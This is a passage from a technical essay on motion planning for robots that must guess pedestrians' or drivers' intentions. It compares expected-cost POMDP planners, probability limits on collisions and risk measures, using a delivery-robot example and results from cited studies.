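- the probability of each observation, given the new state and the action
- a cost for each action in each state
- a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which makes later costs count for less

*Intention-Aware Motion Planning* (Bandyopadhyay, Won and colleagues, 2012) simplifies the problem by separating what the robot can see from what it can't. A robot that sees all the positions and speeds needs to assign probabilities only to the person's possible intents. With 1,000 possible arrangements of robot and person and four intents, it tracks four probabilities instead of 4,000.

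The lowest average cost that the robot can achieve from $x$ with belief $b$ satisfies the Bellman equation:

$$V(x,b) = \min_a \left\{ \sum_i b(i)\,C(x,i,a) + \gamma \sum_{x'} P(x' \mid x,b,a)\, V(x',b') \right\}.$$

The first sum is the average cost of the next step, and the second covers the steps after it. For each arrangement $x'$ that might come next, the robot uses Bayes' rule to work out the belief $b'$ it would then hold, and finds the lowest cost it could achieve from there.

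*Intention-Aware Online POMDP Planning for Autonomous Driving in a Crowd* (Bai, Cai and colleagues, 2015) gives an example of what goes wrong without the second sum. A car assigns probability 0.51 to a pedestrian staying on the pavement. It acts on this more likely intent and accelerates. The pedestrian then turns, and the probability of staying falls to 0.35, but by now the car is moving too fast to stop. A planner that solves the Bellman equation accounts for this possibility before the car accelerates.

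### Searching part of the tree

A planner that solves the equation exactly must consider a branching tree of every possible sequence of actions and observations. With three actions and three possible observations at each step, a ten-step plan has $9^{10}$ branches, or about 3.5 billion. Bai and colleagues' self-driving golf cart had three actions and about $10^{31}$ possible observations, and it planned 90 steps ahead.

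Some planners do most of their computation in advance. In the one-step example, the lowest cost at each belief is the lowest of the three straight lines $200p$, $3+10p$ and 8. Longer plans add more lines, each giving the cost of one complete plan. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues used a solver that stores such lines and refines them only at beliefs the robot could reach. The robot then looks up the best line for its current belief. This method works for moderately sized problems, but the designer must anticipate the robot's surroundings.

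Bai and colleagues instead searched while the cart was driving. *LeTS-Drive* (2019) credits two algorithms, POMCP and DESPOT, with making such online planning practical. DESPOT, which the golf cart used, first samples a set of scenarios. Each scenario gives every pedestrian an intent drawn from the belief and fixes the random numbers that determine later chance events. An action then has only one result per scenario, so the planner doesn't need to branch over every possible observation. With 100 scenarios, the ten-step example has at most about 5.9 million branches instead of 3.5 billion.

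Even that is too many to search in a third of a second, so DESPOT makes a pessimistic and an optimistic estimate of a branch's value before exploring it fully. The pessimistic estimate comes from simulating a simple rule, such as slowing down near people and speeding up otherwise. The optimistic estimate assumes that nothing blocks the way to the destination. The planner uses both estimates to decide which branches to explore further. It then carries out only the first action of the best plan it has found, updates its belief and starts again.

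### Tests in crowds

Bandyopadhyay and colleagues simulated a car meeting one pedestrian whose destination was unknown. They compared their planner with one that kept the same kind of belief about the destination but acted as if the most likely one were certain. They ran each case 4,500 times and counted an accident whenever the car came within a set distance of the pedestrian.

| Setting | Accidents, likeliest destination | Accidents, POMDP | Average time, likeliest destination | Average time, POMDP |
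|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra crossing, no noise | 4.8% | 0% | 14.8 s | 14.7 s |
| Lane, no noise | 2.5% | 0.3% | 7.6 s | 7.7 s |
| Lane, medium noise | 6.1% | 5.9% | 8.6 s | 8.6 s |
| Narrow street, high noise | 4.0% | 3.2% | 18.4 s | 21.9 s |

Hedging against a hidden intent can mean speeding up. At the zebra crossing, the pedestrian's two possible routes began the same way, so the car's estimated probabilities for them were still nearly equal when it had to commit to an action. The planner that acted on the most likely destination sometimes kept its speed until the car could neither stop nor get past in time. The POMDP planner accelerated early, and the car passed before the pedestrian could reach the road.

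The advantage mostly disappeared when the pedestrian's movements were noisy. The difference in the lane with medium noise was small enough to be due to chance. In the narrow street, the POMDP planner had fewer accidents but took 3.5 seconds longer. Planning ahead helps most when the robot can expect to learn something useful from the person's next few steps.

Bai and colleagues tested their planner on a real golf cart in a busy university plaza. One algorithm chose the cart's path, and the POMDP planner chose its speed three times a second, taking account of the six nearest pedestrians. In one test, a pedestrian slowed down and stopped to make a phone call. The cart kept slowing even after the planner rated standing still as the pedestrian's most likely intent, because the planner gave some probability to other intents and a collision carried a very large penalty. The cart accelerated once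 the planner assigned a higher probability to the pedestrian standing still.

The cart never faced the same crowd twice, so the researchers compared methods in simulation, replaying recorded pedestrians in more than 10,000 trials. They counted a near miss when the cart came within half a metre of someone at over one metre a second. The POMDP planner's near-miss rate was 0.43 per cent, compared with 1.92 per cent for a controller that reacted only to the distance of the nearest person. The planner also reached its destination in 39 seconds, while the controller took 48. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that the rival controller was very simple, so the result shows that looking ahead helps, but not that a POMDP does it better than other methods.

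Later work improved both the predictions and the search. *PORCA* (2018) used a pedestrian model that accounts for interactions as well as intentions. The model scored 0.80 in a trajectory prediction test, compared with 0.52 for assuming that people keep a constant velocity. *Intention-Aware Navigation in Crowds with Extended-Space POMDP Planning* (Gupta, Hayes and Sunberg, 2022) let the planner choose steering and speed together. In an open field with 400 simulated pedestrians, this reduced the average journey from 116 seconds to 90. None of the planners came within a metre of anyone while moving, so the change saved time without improving safety.

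*Beyond Fixed Goal Delivery* found a safety benefit from choosing steering and speed together in a harder task, in which the robot had to catch up with a moving person in a crowd. The study ran 500 trials for each planner and crowd size in a 50-metre square. With 50 people, the planners performed about equally well. With 200, the planner that chose steering and speed together got the robot to its target in 97 per cent of trials without bringing it within a metre of anyone while it was moving. The figure was 66 per cent for a planner that first fixed a path to the target's predicted position, and 44 per cent for one that aimed at the target's current position.

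All three planners used the same beliefs and the same penalty for coming too close. The fixed-path planner that predicted the target's movement reached the target in 96 per cent of trials, compared with 98 per cent for the best planner, but came too close to someone far more often. A high penalty for harm therefore isn't enough if the search leaves out the actions that would avoid it.

These crowd simulations favour the method in one respect. In both *Beyond Fixed Goal Delivery* and the work by Gupta and colleagues, the simulated people walked towards one of four corners, as the planner assumed they would, so the robot's list of intents was always complete. The results show how well the planners work when their model of people is good, but not how much worse they would do if it were inaccurate.

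### Assuming that the answer is about to arrive

A cheaper approximation is to assume that the robot will learn the person's intent after its next step. The planner solves the problem separately for each known intent, which is much easier, and averages the results:

$$Q(x,b,a) \approx \sum_i b(i)\, Q_i(x,a).$$

$Q_i(x,a)$ is the cost of taking action $a$ now and then acting optimally for intent $i$. Engineers call this method QMDP or hindsight optimisation, and usually cite *Learning Policies for Partially Observable Environments* (Littman, Cassandra and Kaelbling, 1995) as its source.

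The approximation is always optimistic. A delivery robot that knew each person's intent would lose an average of only 0.1 × 8 = 0.8 seconds, compared with 4 seconds for the best single choice without that knowledge.

Suppose the robot can take two more actions. It can pause for 1 second, which reveals nothing, or sound a chime for 1.5 seconds, which makes the person show what they intend. Nobody moves into the path during either action.

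| Action | Cost according to QMDP | True lowest cost |
|---|---|---|
| Creep | 4 | 4 |
| Pause | 1 + 0.8 = 1.8 | 1 + 2.3 = 3.3 |
| Chime | 1.5 + 0.8 = 2.3 | 1.5 + 0.8 = 2.3 |

The chime is the best choice, but QMDP chooses the pause. It assumes that the robot will know the intent after either action, so it places no value on the information from the chime and avoids the extra half-second. After the pause, the robot's belief is still 0.1, so the calculation gives the same answer and the robot pauses again. This could continue indefinitely.

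This matters less if the robot gets information without seeking it. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (Javdani, Admoni and colleagues, 2017) used QMDP for a robot arm that a person steers with a joystick. The person's movements reveal their goal as they steer, so the robot rarely needs to investigate. An arm that did investigate might push the person towards a place where their next movement would reveal more. The earlier *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (2015) argues that people would probably be frustrated by a robot that treated them as a source of answers.

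Averaging also let the arm help before the person's goal was clear. In a feeding task, it could move the fork towards all the pieces of food on a plate. A rival method that waited until it was confident of one goal helped only 31 per cent of the time on average. Javdani and colleagues report that people finished faster and used the joystick less with the averaging method, and preferred it for feeding but not for a simpler grasping task.

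A delivery robot has less reason to rely on the shortcut. The person at the kerb may stand still until the last moment, and the robot may have to act to find out what they intend.

### Pricing an injury in seconds

Many people would object to a robot that treats a broken collarbone as equivalent to some number of seconds of delay. One alternative is to put safety strictly first and consider delay only when two actions are equally safe. Such a robot would always wait for the person at the kerb. This rule violates the continuity condition, because no mixture of a quick trip and a collision could be exactly as good as a short wait.

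A robot that sometimes accepts risk acts as if it had a price for harm, even if nobody has written one down. If it creeps at a belief of 0.1, its choice is consistent with any price from 158 to 5,000 seconds. If it also goes at a belief of 0.2, its price must be below 79 seconds, so no single price fits both choices. It could have fewer collisions for the same delay by going when the belief is 0.1 and creeping when it is 0.2. A limit on the probability of a collision also implies a price, though it doesn't state one.

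This is a good argument for consistency, but it shows only that a robot needs some way to compare an injury with a delay when it can't avoid both. It doesn't establish how heavily to weigh harm, or that an injury and a delay are the same kind of loss.

A more realistic price would also make the robot much more cautious than the running example suggests. Suppose the robot's time is worth about $20 an hour and a collision costs $20,000 on average. One collision then costs as much as 1,000 hours of the robot's time, or 3.6 million seconds. At that price, the robot would wait whenever the chance of the person crossing was above about 1 in 7,200. Averaging doesn't by itself make a robot reckless, but a designer may find that a realistic price makes the robot too slow to be useful, and be tempted to lower it.

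### Rare disasters

Majumdar and Pavone mainly object that an average can hide a small chance of something terrible. If a collision counts as 1,000 seconds of delay, the delivery robot rates creeping, which has a 1-in-1,000 chance of a collision, the same as a safe detour that takes 4 seconds. Most people would want it to take the detour.

A defender of averaging can reply that this preference shows the price of harm is too low. If the designer raises it to 2,000 seconds, the expected cost of creeping is 5 seconds and the robot takes the detour. The designer can also use a cost curve that gets steeper as losses grow. Majumdar and Pavone accept that a designer can add caution this way, but warn that doing so carelessly can turn into "cost function hacking" and lead to irrational behaviour.

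Assigning a higher cost to a collision doesn't help if the estimated probability of one is wrong. If the chance of a collision while creeping is 0.005 rather than 0.001, creeping has the same expected cost as waiting, and a designer would need a great many trials to tell the two probabilities apart.

Planners that sample possible futures can also miss unlikely dangers. The planner in *Beyond Fixed Goal Delivery* draws 50 scenarios at each step. If it gives one of a person's possible goals a probability of 1 per cent, there is a 60 per cent chance that none of the 50 scenarios will include that goal. The planner's average then leaves out any harm the goal could lead to, however large the penalty for that harm. Drawing new scenarios every half-second helps, but the planner may draw the dangerous one too late. A designer can reduce the problem by sampling dangerous intents more often and giving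 each of those scenarios less weight. Bai and colleagues' golf cart also had an emergency brake for anyone who came within half a metre.

### Penalties tuned to look right

Designers often choose penalties by watching what the robot does. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues adjusted theirs so that their planner took about as long as a rival planner, which made the accident rates easier to compare. That is reasonable in an experiment, but the resulting penalty reflects the rival planner's speed rather than a judgement of how bad an accident is.

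Several other settings affect how much weight a planner effectively gives a collision. The planners in Gupta and colleagues and *Beyond Fixed Goal Delivery* also penalise sudden braking, so avoiding a collision at the last moment lowers a plan's score. With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.95$, a collision ten steps ahead counts for about 60 per cent as much as one now.

Tuning the penalties can be a sensible way to find out what people want, since people can judge a robot's behaviour more easily than they can say how many seconds of delay avoiding an accident is worth. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues treat the adjustable penalties as a practical advantage. For a car at a road junction, they varied the rewards and plotted the accident rate against the time taken to cross. A regulator or the public could use such a curve to see how much the accident rate rises for each second saved.

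The greater danger is that tuning the price can hide a mistake elsewhere. Suppose a predictor reports three times the true chance of crossing, which makes the robot seem too cautious. The designer reduces the price from 1,000 seconds to 333, and the robot behaves well. Later an engineer installs an accurate predictor. When someone has a 3 per cent chance of crossing, the product $pH$ is now 10, so the robot goes. At the original price it would have crept. Installing the better predictor has made a collision with this person 20 times as likely, because the reduced price had been compensating for the old predictor's overestimates.

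### Who bears the risk

Adding up costs ignores that the delivery company saves the time while the pedestrian bears the risk. A designer can respond by raising $H$ to give the pedestrian's injury more weight than the company's delay, though the company may prefer a lower figure. The cash deposit that Majumdar and Pavone imagined would not settle how large $H$ should be. If it covered only the bills the owner expects to pay, it would leave out injuries for which the owner expects no claim.

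Some planners set penalties according to who is assumed to be responsible for avoiding a collision. Gupta and colleagues penalise a vehicle for coming too close to a pedestrian only while the vehicle is moving, because they assume that the pedestrian is responsible for avoiding a stationary one. *Beyond Fixed Goal Delivery* uses a similar rule. The rule avoids penalising a stationary robot when people brush past it, but it also means that a robot incurs no collision penalty if it stops in front of a cyclist who then rides into it.

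Weights and rules of this kind still don't capture how evenly the risk is spread. Suppose the delivery robot must pass two pedestrians. If it keeps to the left, it has a 0.001 chance of hitting the first and no chance of hitting the second. If it goes between them, it has a 0.0006 chance of hitting each, for a total risk of 0.0012. A planner that minimises the average number of injuries therefore keeps left, but one that minimises the largest risk to any one person goes between them.

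A designer can combine the two aims by adding the largest individual risk, multiplied by a weight $w$, to the total:

$$J = \sum_k r_k + w \max_k r_k,$$

where $r_k$ is the risk to person $k$. The robot keeps left if $w$ is below 0.5 and goes between the pedestrians if it is above. The choice of $w$ is a moral judgement about how much extra total risk is acceptable for the sake of a fairer share.

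This formula breaks the independence condition, so it does more than change the cost function. Suppose the robot could also keep to the right, with a 0.001 chance of hitting the second pedestrian and no chance of hitting the first. Under the usual rule, left and right are equally good, and tossing a coin to choose between them is no better. Under the new formula, the coin toss is better because each pedestrian faces a risk of 0.0005, instead of one facing 0.001. Someone who thinks the coin toss is fairer therefore has a reason to reject expected cost, whatever the price of harm.

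## Limits on the probability of harm

Instead of putting a price on a collision, a designer can limit how likely one may be. The planner then looks for the quickest policy within that limit:

$$\min_\pi E[\text{delay}] \quad\text{subject to}\quad P(\text{collision}) \le \delta.$$

The second part is a *chance constraint*, and $\delta$ is the highest acceptable probability. With $\delta = 0.05$, the delivery robot may take any of its three actions, so it goes. With $\delta = 0.01$, it may not go, because going has a 0.02 chance of a collision, so it creeps. With $\delta = 0.0005$, it may only wait.

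A limit on the probability of harm is easy to explain to whoever has to approve a plan. *Mixed Strategy for Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control* (Ono, El Chamie and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of the Mars rovers Spirit and Opportunity. When deciding on course corrections, ground operators required a 91 per cent chance of a successful landing for one rover and 96 per cent for the other. A limit also seems to spare the designer from deciding how many seconds of delay would be as bad as an injury.

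### The price implied by a limit

A robot that creeps under a limit of 0.01 uses only a tenth of the risk it is allowed. It can use the rest by choosing at random. If it goes with probability $q$ and otherwise creeps, it just meets the limit when

$$0.02q + 0.001(1-q) = 0.01, \quad\text{so}\quad q \approx 0.47.$$

Its average delay falls from 3 seconds to 1.6. No other mixture of the three actions does better.

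Ono and colleagues prove that a planner with one limit never needs to mix more than two policies, and that both must minimise the sum of expected time and expected collision penalty for some penalty per collision. For going and creeping, that penalty is 158 seconds, the value at which a robot that minimises this sum switches from one to the other. It is also the time saved per unit of added collision probability, so raising the limit by 0.001 would save another 0.158 seconds.

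| Limit | Quickest mixture | Average delay | Implied price of a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Always go | 0 s | 0 s |
| 0.01 | Go 47%, creep 53% | 1.6 s | 158 s |
| 0.0005 | Creep 50%, wait 50% | 5.5 s | 5,000 s |

Randomising can shorten the average path a lot when a robot chooses between two very different routes. In one of Ono and colleagues' simulations, a robot had to cross a map with at most a 2 per cent chance of hitting an obstacle. The best single policy had an average path length of 130.8. A mixture that took a riskier short cut 83 per cent of the time reduced the average to 104.2. But in another test, randomising helped on only 37 of 200 randomly generated maps, and often only slightly.

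A more serious objection near people is that, if the result of the coin toss is to go, the robot knowingly takes a 2 per cent risk with the person in front of it, twice the limit. Ono and colleagues' robot tosses the coin once and sticks to the result. If the delivery robot checked its plan again after the toss, it would find that going was no longer allowed.

If the robot doesn't randomise, its limit implies only a range for how much delay it would accept to avoid a collision, and that range can change from one encounter to the next. Suppose a person has a 0.04 chance of crossing, and creeping would take a tenth of a second longer than going. Going has a 0.008 chance of a collision, which is within the 0.01 limit, so the robot goes. Creeping would have cut the risk by 95 per cent, so the robot's choice makes sense only if avoiding a collision is worth no more than 13 seconds of delay. With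 the original person at the kerb, the same robot accepts a 3-second delay to avoid a risk of 0.019, which makes sense only if avoiding a collision is worth at least 158 seconds.

Xiao, Dufek and Murphy (2019), in *Explicit-risk-aware Path Planning with Reward Maximization*, argue that penalties and probability limits both require someone to pick an arbitrary figure for harm. They propose choosing the path with the highest ratio of reward to risk instead. This doesn't help the delivery robot, because waiting has zero risk and any reward divided by zero is infinite. Someone also has to choose the fuzzy rules or weights that combine factors such as the number of turns and the distance to obstacles into their risk scores.

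The best defence of a limit is that a pedestrian might reasonably claim that nobody should expose them to more than a certain risk, however much time it would save. A penalty for collisions can't express that claim. Someone who accepts it has no reason to want the robot to trade time against risk at the same rate everywhere. But the claim doesn't entitle the robot to take as much risk as the limit allows. A planner can respect the limit and still penalise the risk of collision that remains, and a robot that did so would accept the delay of a tenth of a second.

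A very high penalty for harm and a very strict limit on its probability lead to the same behaviour. *Bi-directional Value Learning for Risk-aware Planning Under Uncertainty* (2019) proves that, without discounting, the policy with the lowest expected cost also has the lowest probability of failure as the penalty for failure goes to infinity. The delivery robot already waits at any penalty above 5,000 seconds.

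### How risk adds up over time

A real plan has many steps, and the robot may know only the chance of a collision at each one. Suppose a path has 20 steps with a 1 per cent chance at each. The risk of the whole path depends on how the steps are related:

| Way of combining the steps | Risk of the path | When it is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Add them up | 20% | The person might be in the way at one step, but never at two |
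| Treat them as independent, $1 - 0.99^{20}$ | 18.2% | Being in the way at one step says nothing about the others |
| Take the largest | 1% | A person who is in the way at one step is in the way at all of them |

The risk of harm along a robot's path is at least the largest risk at any single step and at most the sum of the risks at all steps. Hidden intent can produce either extreme. If there is a 1 per cent chance that someone means to stand in the path throughout, the risk is 1 per cent at each step and also 1 per cent for the whole path. If there is instead a 20 per cent chance that they will dart across at some unknown moment, the path's risk is 20 per cent, which is the sum of the smaller risks at each step.

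The quadcopter planner of Fisac and colleagues estimated the risk of collision over a whole period as the highest risk at any single time step. Calculating the overall risk exactly means considering every route the person might take, which was too slow for planning in real time. They rejected treating the steps as independent, which they considered unrealistic and too cautious, because people move continuously and someone who is out of the way now will probably still be out of the way a moment later. They instead went to the opposite extreme and assumed that a person who avoids the robot at one step avoids it at all the others. The resulting estimate is a lower bound on the overall risk.

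They admit that the estimate "will err on the side of optimism", but they argue that because the robot keeps replanning, it can abandon a path before a collision if the estimated risk rises.

This reply works only if the robot gets a warning while it still has room to act on it. The quadcopter's planned speed was at most 0.25 metres a second, so it needed little room to stop. A car needs much more, and even a stationary quadcopter can't get out of the way of someone walking at a metre a second. Replanning also applies the risk limit afresh to each new plan. If the robot accepted a new 1 per cent risk at each of 20 steps, every plan would be within the limit, but the total risk could be well above 1 per cent.

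Small risks add up over a robot's working life. When the delivery robot creeps, it accepts a 0.001 chance of a collision each time it meets a person. Over 1,000 independent meetings, the chance of at least one collision is $1 - 0.999^{1000}$, or 63 per cent. If each of the roughly 5,000 delivery robots in the United States had 100 such meetings a day, they would hit about 500 people daily.

To keep the chance of a collision over 1,000 meetings to at most 1 per cent, a designer would have to limit the chance at each meeting to about 1 in 100,000. The robot could then creep past only those people with less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of crossing. A limit is therefore hard to interpret unless the designer specifies whether it covers a step, a meeting, a journey or a year of a whole fleet's work.

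### Sharing out the allowance

Because the sum never underestimates the risk, a planner can divide a limit for a whole journey into smaller limits for its parts. The journey is within its limit if

$$\delta_1 + \delta_2 + \dots + \delta_T \le \delta.$$

Giving every part an equal share of the limit is simplest, but it can waste time. Suppose the robot must pass two people with a total limit of 0.006. The first has a 0.1 chance of crossing, as before, and the second has a 0.02 chance, so passing the second without slowing carries a risk of 0.004. With equal shares of 0.003, the robot must creep past both and loses 6 seconds. If the planner gives 0.001 to the first meeting and 0.005 to the second, the robot creeps past only the first person and loses 3 seconds. Engineers call dividing the limit *risk allocation*, and the planner can choose the shares at the same time as the path.

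Ono and colleagues divide the limit in this way among every combination of obstacle and time step. They regard the extra caution from adding up the risks as trivial in most practical cases, where the limit is very small, for example below 0.01. That is reasonable when separate gusts of wind might push a robot into separate walls, but less convincing when the danger at every step comes from one person's intent. For someone who might stand in the robot's path throughout, the sum is 20 times the true risk, however small the limit is.

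### Limits on a whole policy

A planner can avoid counting the same collision twice by following each possible future from beginning to end. Let $r(b)$ be the chance of a collision at the present step, given the belief $b$. The chance of a collision at any time from now on is

$$R(b) = r(b) + \bigl(1-r(b)\bigr)\sum_o P(o \mid \text{no collision})\,R(b'_o),$$

where $b'_o$ is the belief after observation $o$ if the robot has hit nobody so far. A POMDP with a limit on this total is a *chance-constrained POMDP*. The limit applies to a policy, so the robot can plan to take more risk after some observations than after others.

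Suppose the delivery robot can watch the person's head for a moment before choosing, at no cost. Sixty per cent of people who mean to cross turn towards the road, compared with 20 per cent of those who don't. The robot could creep if the person turns and go if they don't. Its chance of a collision is then

$$\underbrace{0.1 \times 0.6 \times 0.01}_{\text{turns, robot creeps}} + \underbrace{0.1 \times 0.4 \times 0.2}_{\text{does not turn, robot goes}} = 0.0086.$$

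The probability of harm is within a limit of 0.01, and the average delay is only 0.72 seconds because the robot creeps in just 24 per cent of meetings. Without the observation, it would have had to creep every time or choose at random whether to creep.

Finding the best policy requires searching through many possible actions and observations. Rodrigues Quemel e Assis Santana, Thiébaux and Williams (2016) present RAO\*, an algorithm that narrows this search with two quick estimates. An estimate of cost directs it towards promising actions. An estimate of future risk that is never higher than the true risk lets it discard an action early if the estimate is already over the limit.

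If the robot runs out of time and stops the search early, the true risk can be much larger than the algorithm reports. *Expectation Optimization with Probabilistic Guarantees in POMDPs with Discounted-sum Objectives* (2018) points out that the best policy found so far may rely on unexplored branches, where the algorithm has only its optimistic estimate. The algorithm also considers only policies without randomisation, so it can miss the quickest way to meet a limit. *Vulcan* (2018) says that good estimates are hard to write for an unfamiliar environment, and proposes a search based on random simulation that needs only a rough guess at the best action in each situation.

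### Limits on the belief itself

When the robot follows the policy of watching the person's head and the person doesn't turn, its belief that they mean to cross falls to 0.053. Going then carries a risk of 0.0105, which is over the limit. The policy as a whole complies only because the robot averages this risk with the much lower one it takes when the person turns.

Zhitnikov and Indelman (2023), in *Risk Aware Adaptive Belief-dependent Probabilistically Constrained Continuous POMDP Planning*, criticise ordinary chance constraints for this kind of averaging. They note that RAO\* partly fixes the problem by applying the limit again from every belief the robot might reach before the end of the plan. In the example, the robot would then have to creep whether or not the person turned. The rule also forbids the coin toss, for the same reason. If a robot has watched someone and concluded that going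 is too dangerous, the care it would have taken had they moved differently hardly justifies going. This is a reason to accept the rule, even though it increases the average delay from 0.72 seconds to 3 to remove an excess of only 0.0005.

Even this version averages over everything the robot might observe after each of those beliefs. Zhitnikov and Indelman instead check every belief in a possible future separately. Written as a limit on harm, their condition is

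$$P\bigl(\text{the chance of harm is at most } \delta \text{ under every future belief}\bigr) \ge 1 - \epsilon.$$

The designer sets $\delta$ to limit the danger the robot may be in, and $\epsilon$ to limit the chance that its observations will lead it into greater danger than that. With $\epsilon = 0$, the planner can discard an action as soon as one simulated observation leads to an unacceptable belief. In simulations, the method's algorithms ran much faster than a chance-constrained planner and performed the same on collisions. The experiments therefore support the method as a way to save computing time, but they don't show that it makes a robot safer.

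### Tests with drivers and cooks

In *Online Risk-Bounded Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles in Dynamic Environments*, Huang, Hong and colleagues (2019) used RAO\* for a simulated car that had to predict what other drivers were about to do. In one scenario the car was to turn left while an oncoming car would either carry on or slow down to let it through. The researchers had people drive the oncoming car 100 times with a steering wheel and pedals, and used the recordings to model both manoeuvres. During a test, the system compared the oncoming car's recent positions with the models, used Bayes' rule to update its belief about what the driver was doing, and searched for the quickest policy within the risk limit. It picked the correct manoeuvre 96 per cent of the time.

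In a second scenario, the car changed lanes among three other cars. Each planner ran 1,000 trials per scenario, and the times are averages over the trials without a collision.

| Planner | Left turn: no collision | Left turn: time | Lane change: no collision | Lane change: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious fixed prediction | 100% | 9.6 s | 100% | 26.7 s |
| Risky fixed prediction | 56.8% | 4.8 s | 28.6% | 19.2 s |
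| Reacts to the other car's braking | 82.1% | 8.9 s | – | – |
| Limit of 0.1% | 100% | 8.6 s | 100% | 24.7 s |
| Limit of 1% | – | – | 99.8% | 23.2 s |

Inferring intent saved one or two seconds compared with the cautious planner. The planner that only watched for braking did badly because drivers sometimes slowed a little and then carried on. Loosening the limit to 1 per cent saved another 1.5 seconds per lane change but led to two collisions in 1,000. On those figures, whoever chose the looser limit would be accepting one collision for about every 740 seconds saved.

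A thousand trials without a collision can't confirm a limit of 0.1 per cent, though. A planner with three times that risk would still have a 5 per cent chance of completing them all without a collision. The test conditions were also favourable, because the simulated car had the exact positions of the others and its models came from people driving in the same simulator. It planned only two actions ahead, because planning time rose steeply with each extra step. To save time, it also ignored any possibility with a probability below 0.0001, which removed about 90 per cent of the possibilities. Ten of these could together add up to almost the whole 0.1 per cent limit.

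A limit can also apply to the chance of misunderstanding what someone wants. In *Helpfulness as a Key Metric of Human-Robot Collaboration*, Freedman, Levine and colleagues (2020) describe a robot that helps to make breakfast without knowing whether the person wants oatmeal, cereal or waffles, all equally likely. It can start helping at once or watch for a while first. An existing program called RIKER chose the robot's actions so that the chance of the team failing stayed below a limit. The researchers ran 2,100 simulations with different limits and measured how much of the person's work the robot saved.

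Stricter limits made the robot less useful, with a marked drop when the limit was around 0.5. When a cautious robot isn't sure what the person wants, its safest action is often to do nothing, which leaves the person with nearly all the work. The simulations probably overstate how well the bolder robots did, because each run stopped at the first failure and didn't count the work of undoing a mistake. Still, caution here just means a slower breakfast, so a limit of 0.5 may be quite sensible, though it would be absurdly high for the risk of a collision.

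### Bumps and serious injuries

A chance constraint limits the probability of a harmful event, regardless of its severity. Two paths that each have a 1 per cent chance of a collision are equally acceptable, even if one risks a nudge at walking pace and the other a broken leg. The delivery robot would probably hit someone less hard when creeping than when going, but the constraint does not account for this difference.

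The problem is worst once a collision is unavoidable. Braking then doesn't change the probability of hitting someone, so a planner that weighs only this probability against delay would not slow down. Similarly, Uber's test car in Tempe was designed not to use emergency braking when braking would make a crash less severe but not prevent it.

A designer can set separate limits for different injuries, such as 0.01 for any contact and 0.0001 for contact above walking speed. This helps, but each limit still ignores differences within its own category. Zhitnikov and Indelman's approach also allows a limit on CVaR, the average over the worst share of outcomes. They apply it to how far the robot strays into an unsafe area, so a small chance of straying very far counts for more than an equal chance of barely crossing the boundary, whereas a limit on probability alone treats the two the same.

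### When no plan is good enough

The delivery robot can always meet its limit by waiting, because the example assumes that waiting harms nobody. A robot already in the middle of a road may have no action that meets its limit. Suppose a cyclist is approaching, and the chance of a collision is 0.02 if the robot carries on, 0.03 if it stops and 0.04 if it reverses. With a limit of 0.01, none of these actions is acceptable, and the constraint gives no way to choose among them. An expected-cost planner can always choose an action, but a planner with a limit needs a second rule for these cases, such as choosing the action with the lowest chance of harm.

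A robot is more likely to find no acceptable path when its belief about what people intend is spread over many possibilities. If each of 30 people near a path has an independent 0.0005 chance of stepping into it and being hit, the chance that at least one is hit is about 0.015. A robot whose limit is lower than that must reject the path, even though it poses little danger to any one person. Fisac and colleagues warn that predictions covering a wide range of positions can severely impede a robot that insists on near-absolute safety, so they leave the acceptable probability to designers or operators. A robot that finds every path too dangerous may stop altogether, which roboticists call the freezing robot problem.

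Loosening the limit in a crowd gets the robot moving again, but gives the people in the crowd less protection than someone walking alone. Setting a separate limit for each person avoids this, but the chance that the robot hits somebody then rises with the size of the crowd.

### When the probabilities are wrong

A poor predictor makes a limit on the probability of harm less reliable, just as it does a penalty for harm. With a limit of 0.01, the delivery robot goes whenever it estimates the chance that the person will cross at 0.05 or less. If its estimates are a third of the true probability, the robot may go when the probability of harm is as high as 0.03.

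In *Online Hybrid-Belief POMDP with Coupled Semantic-Geometric Models* (2025), a simulated robot had to reach a goal while keeping its probability of being safe at 0.95 or above, without knowing for certain what kinds of object surrounded it or which areas they made unsafe. The researchers tested several methods of estimating the belief, using the same limit and cost function for each, and the robot's path differed depending on the method. The uncertainty was about objects, but a belief about people's intent enters the calculation in the same way.

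Searching for the quickest plan makes such errors worse. Suppose 100 routes all have a true risk of 2 per cent, and the robot's estimates range from 0.5 to 3.5 per cent. Only routes whose risk it has underestimated by at least half will pass a 1 per cent limit, so whichever one it picks will have twice the allowed risk. Overestimates don't cancel this out, because the robot never takes the routes they lead it to reject.

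An engineer can leave a margin for error and use past errors to help decide its size. *Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics* (2026) takes this approach for a robot whose model of its own movement is inaccurate. The paper's guarantee holds on average over all the planning problems the robot might face, not for each one. A delivery robot with a similar guarantee for its predictions of people could stay within its limit on the probability of harm overall and still exceed it with everyone who steps out from behind a parked van, if few people do.

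## Risk measures that weigh the worst outcomes

When the delivery robot goes, it loses nothing in 98 per cent of meetings and 1,000 seconds in the other 2 per cent. Averaging spreads that loss over all the meetings, and a limit on the probability of a collision takes no account of how bad the collision is. A designer who wants to avoid both problems can use a risk measure that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes. The robot still picks the action with the lowest number, but it calculates that number from the distribution of losses using the risk measure instead of the average.

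### Four measures

*Mean-variance*, the robotic version of Markowitz's rule for investors, adds a penalty for spread:

$$E[Z] + k\,\mathrm{Var}(Z).$$

Here $Z$ is the random cost and $k$ is the weight of the penalty. The cost of going has a variance of 19,600, and the cost of creeping has a variance of 999. With $k = 0.001$ the robot creeps, and with $k = 0.005$ it waits.

*Value at risk* (VaR) is the lowest cost that the robot exceeds with probability at most $\alpha$:

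$$\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(Z) = \min\{z : P(Z > z) \le \alpha\}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.1$, going has a VaR of 0, because its cost exceeds 0 only 2 per cent of the time. The VaR is 3 for creeping and 8 for waiting, so the robot goes. It would still go if the cost of a collision were a million seconds, because the size of costs beyond the cut-off doesn't affect VaR. Limiting VaR is equivalent to limiting a probability. As Majumdar and Pavone note, requiring $\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(Z) \le 0$ is the same as requiring $P(Z > 0) \le \alpha$.

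*Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) is the average cost over the worst $\alpha$ share of outcomes:

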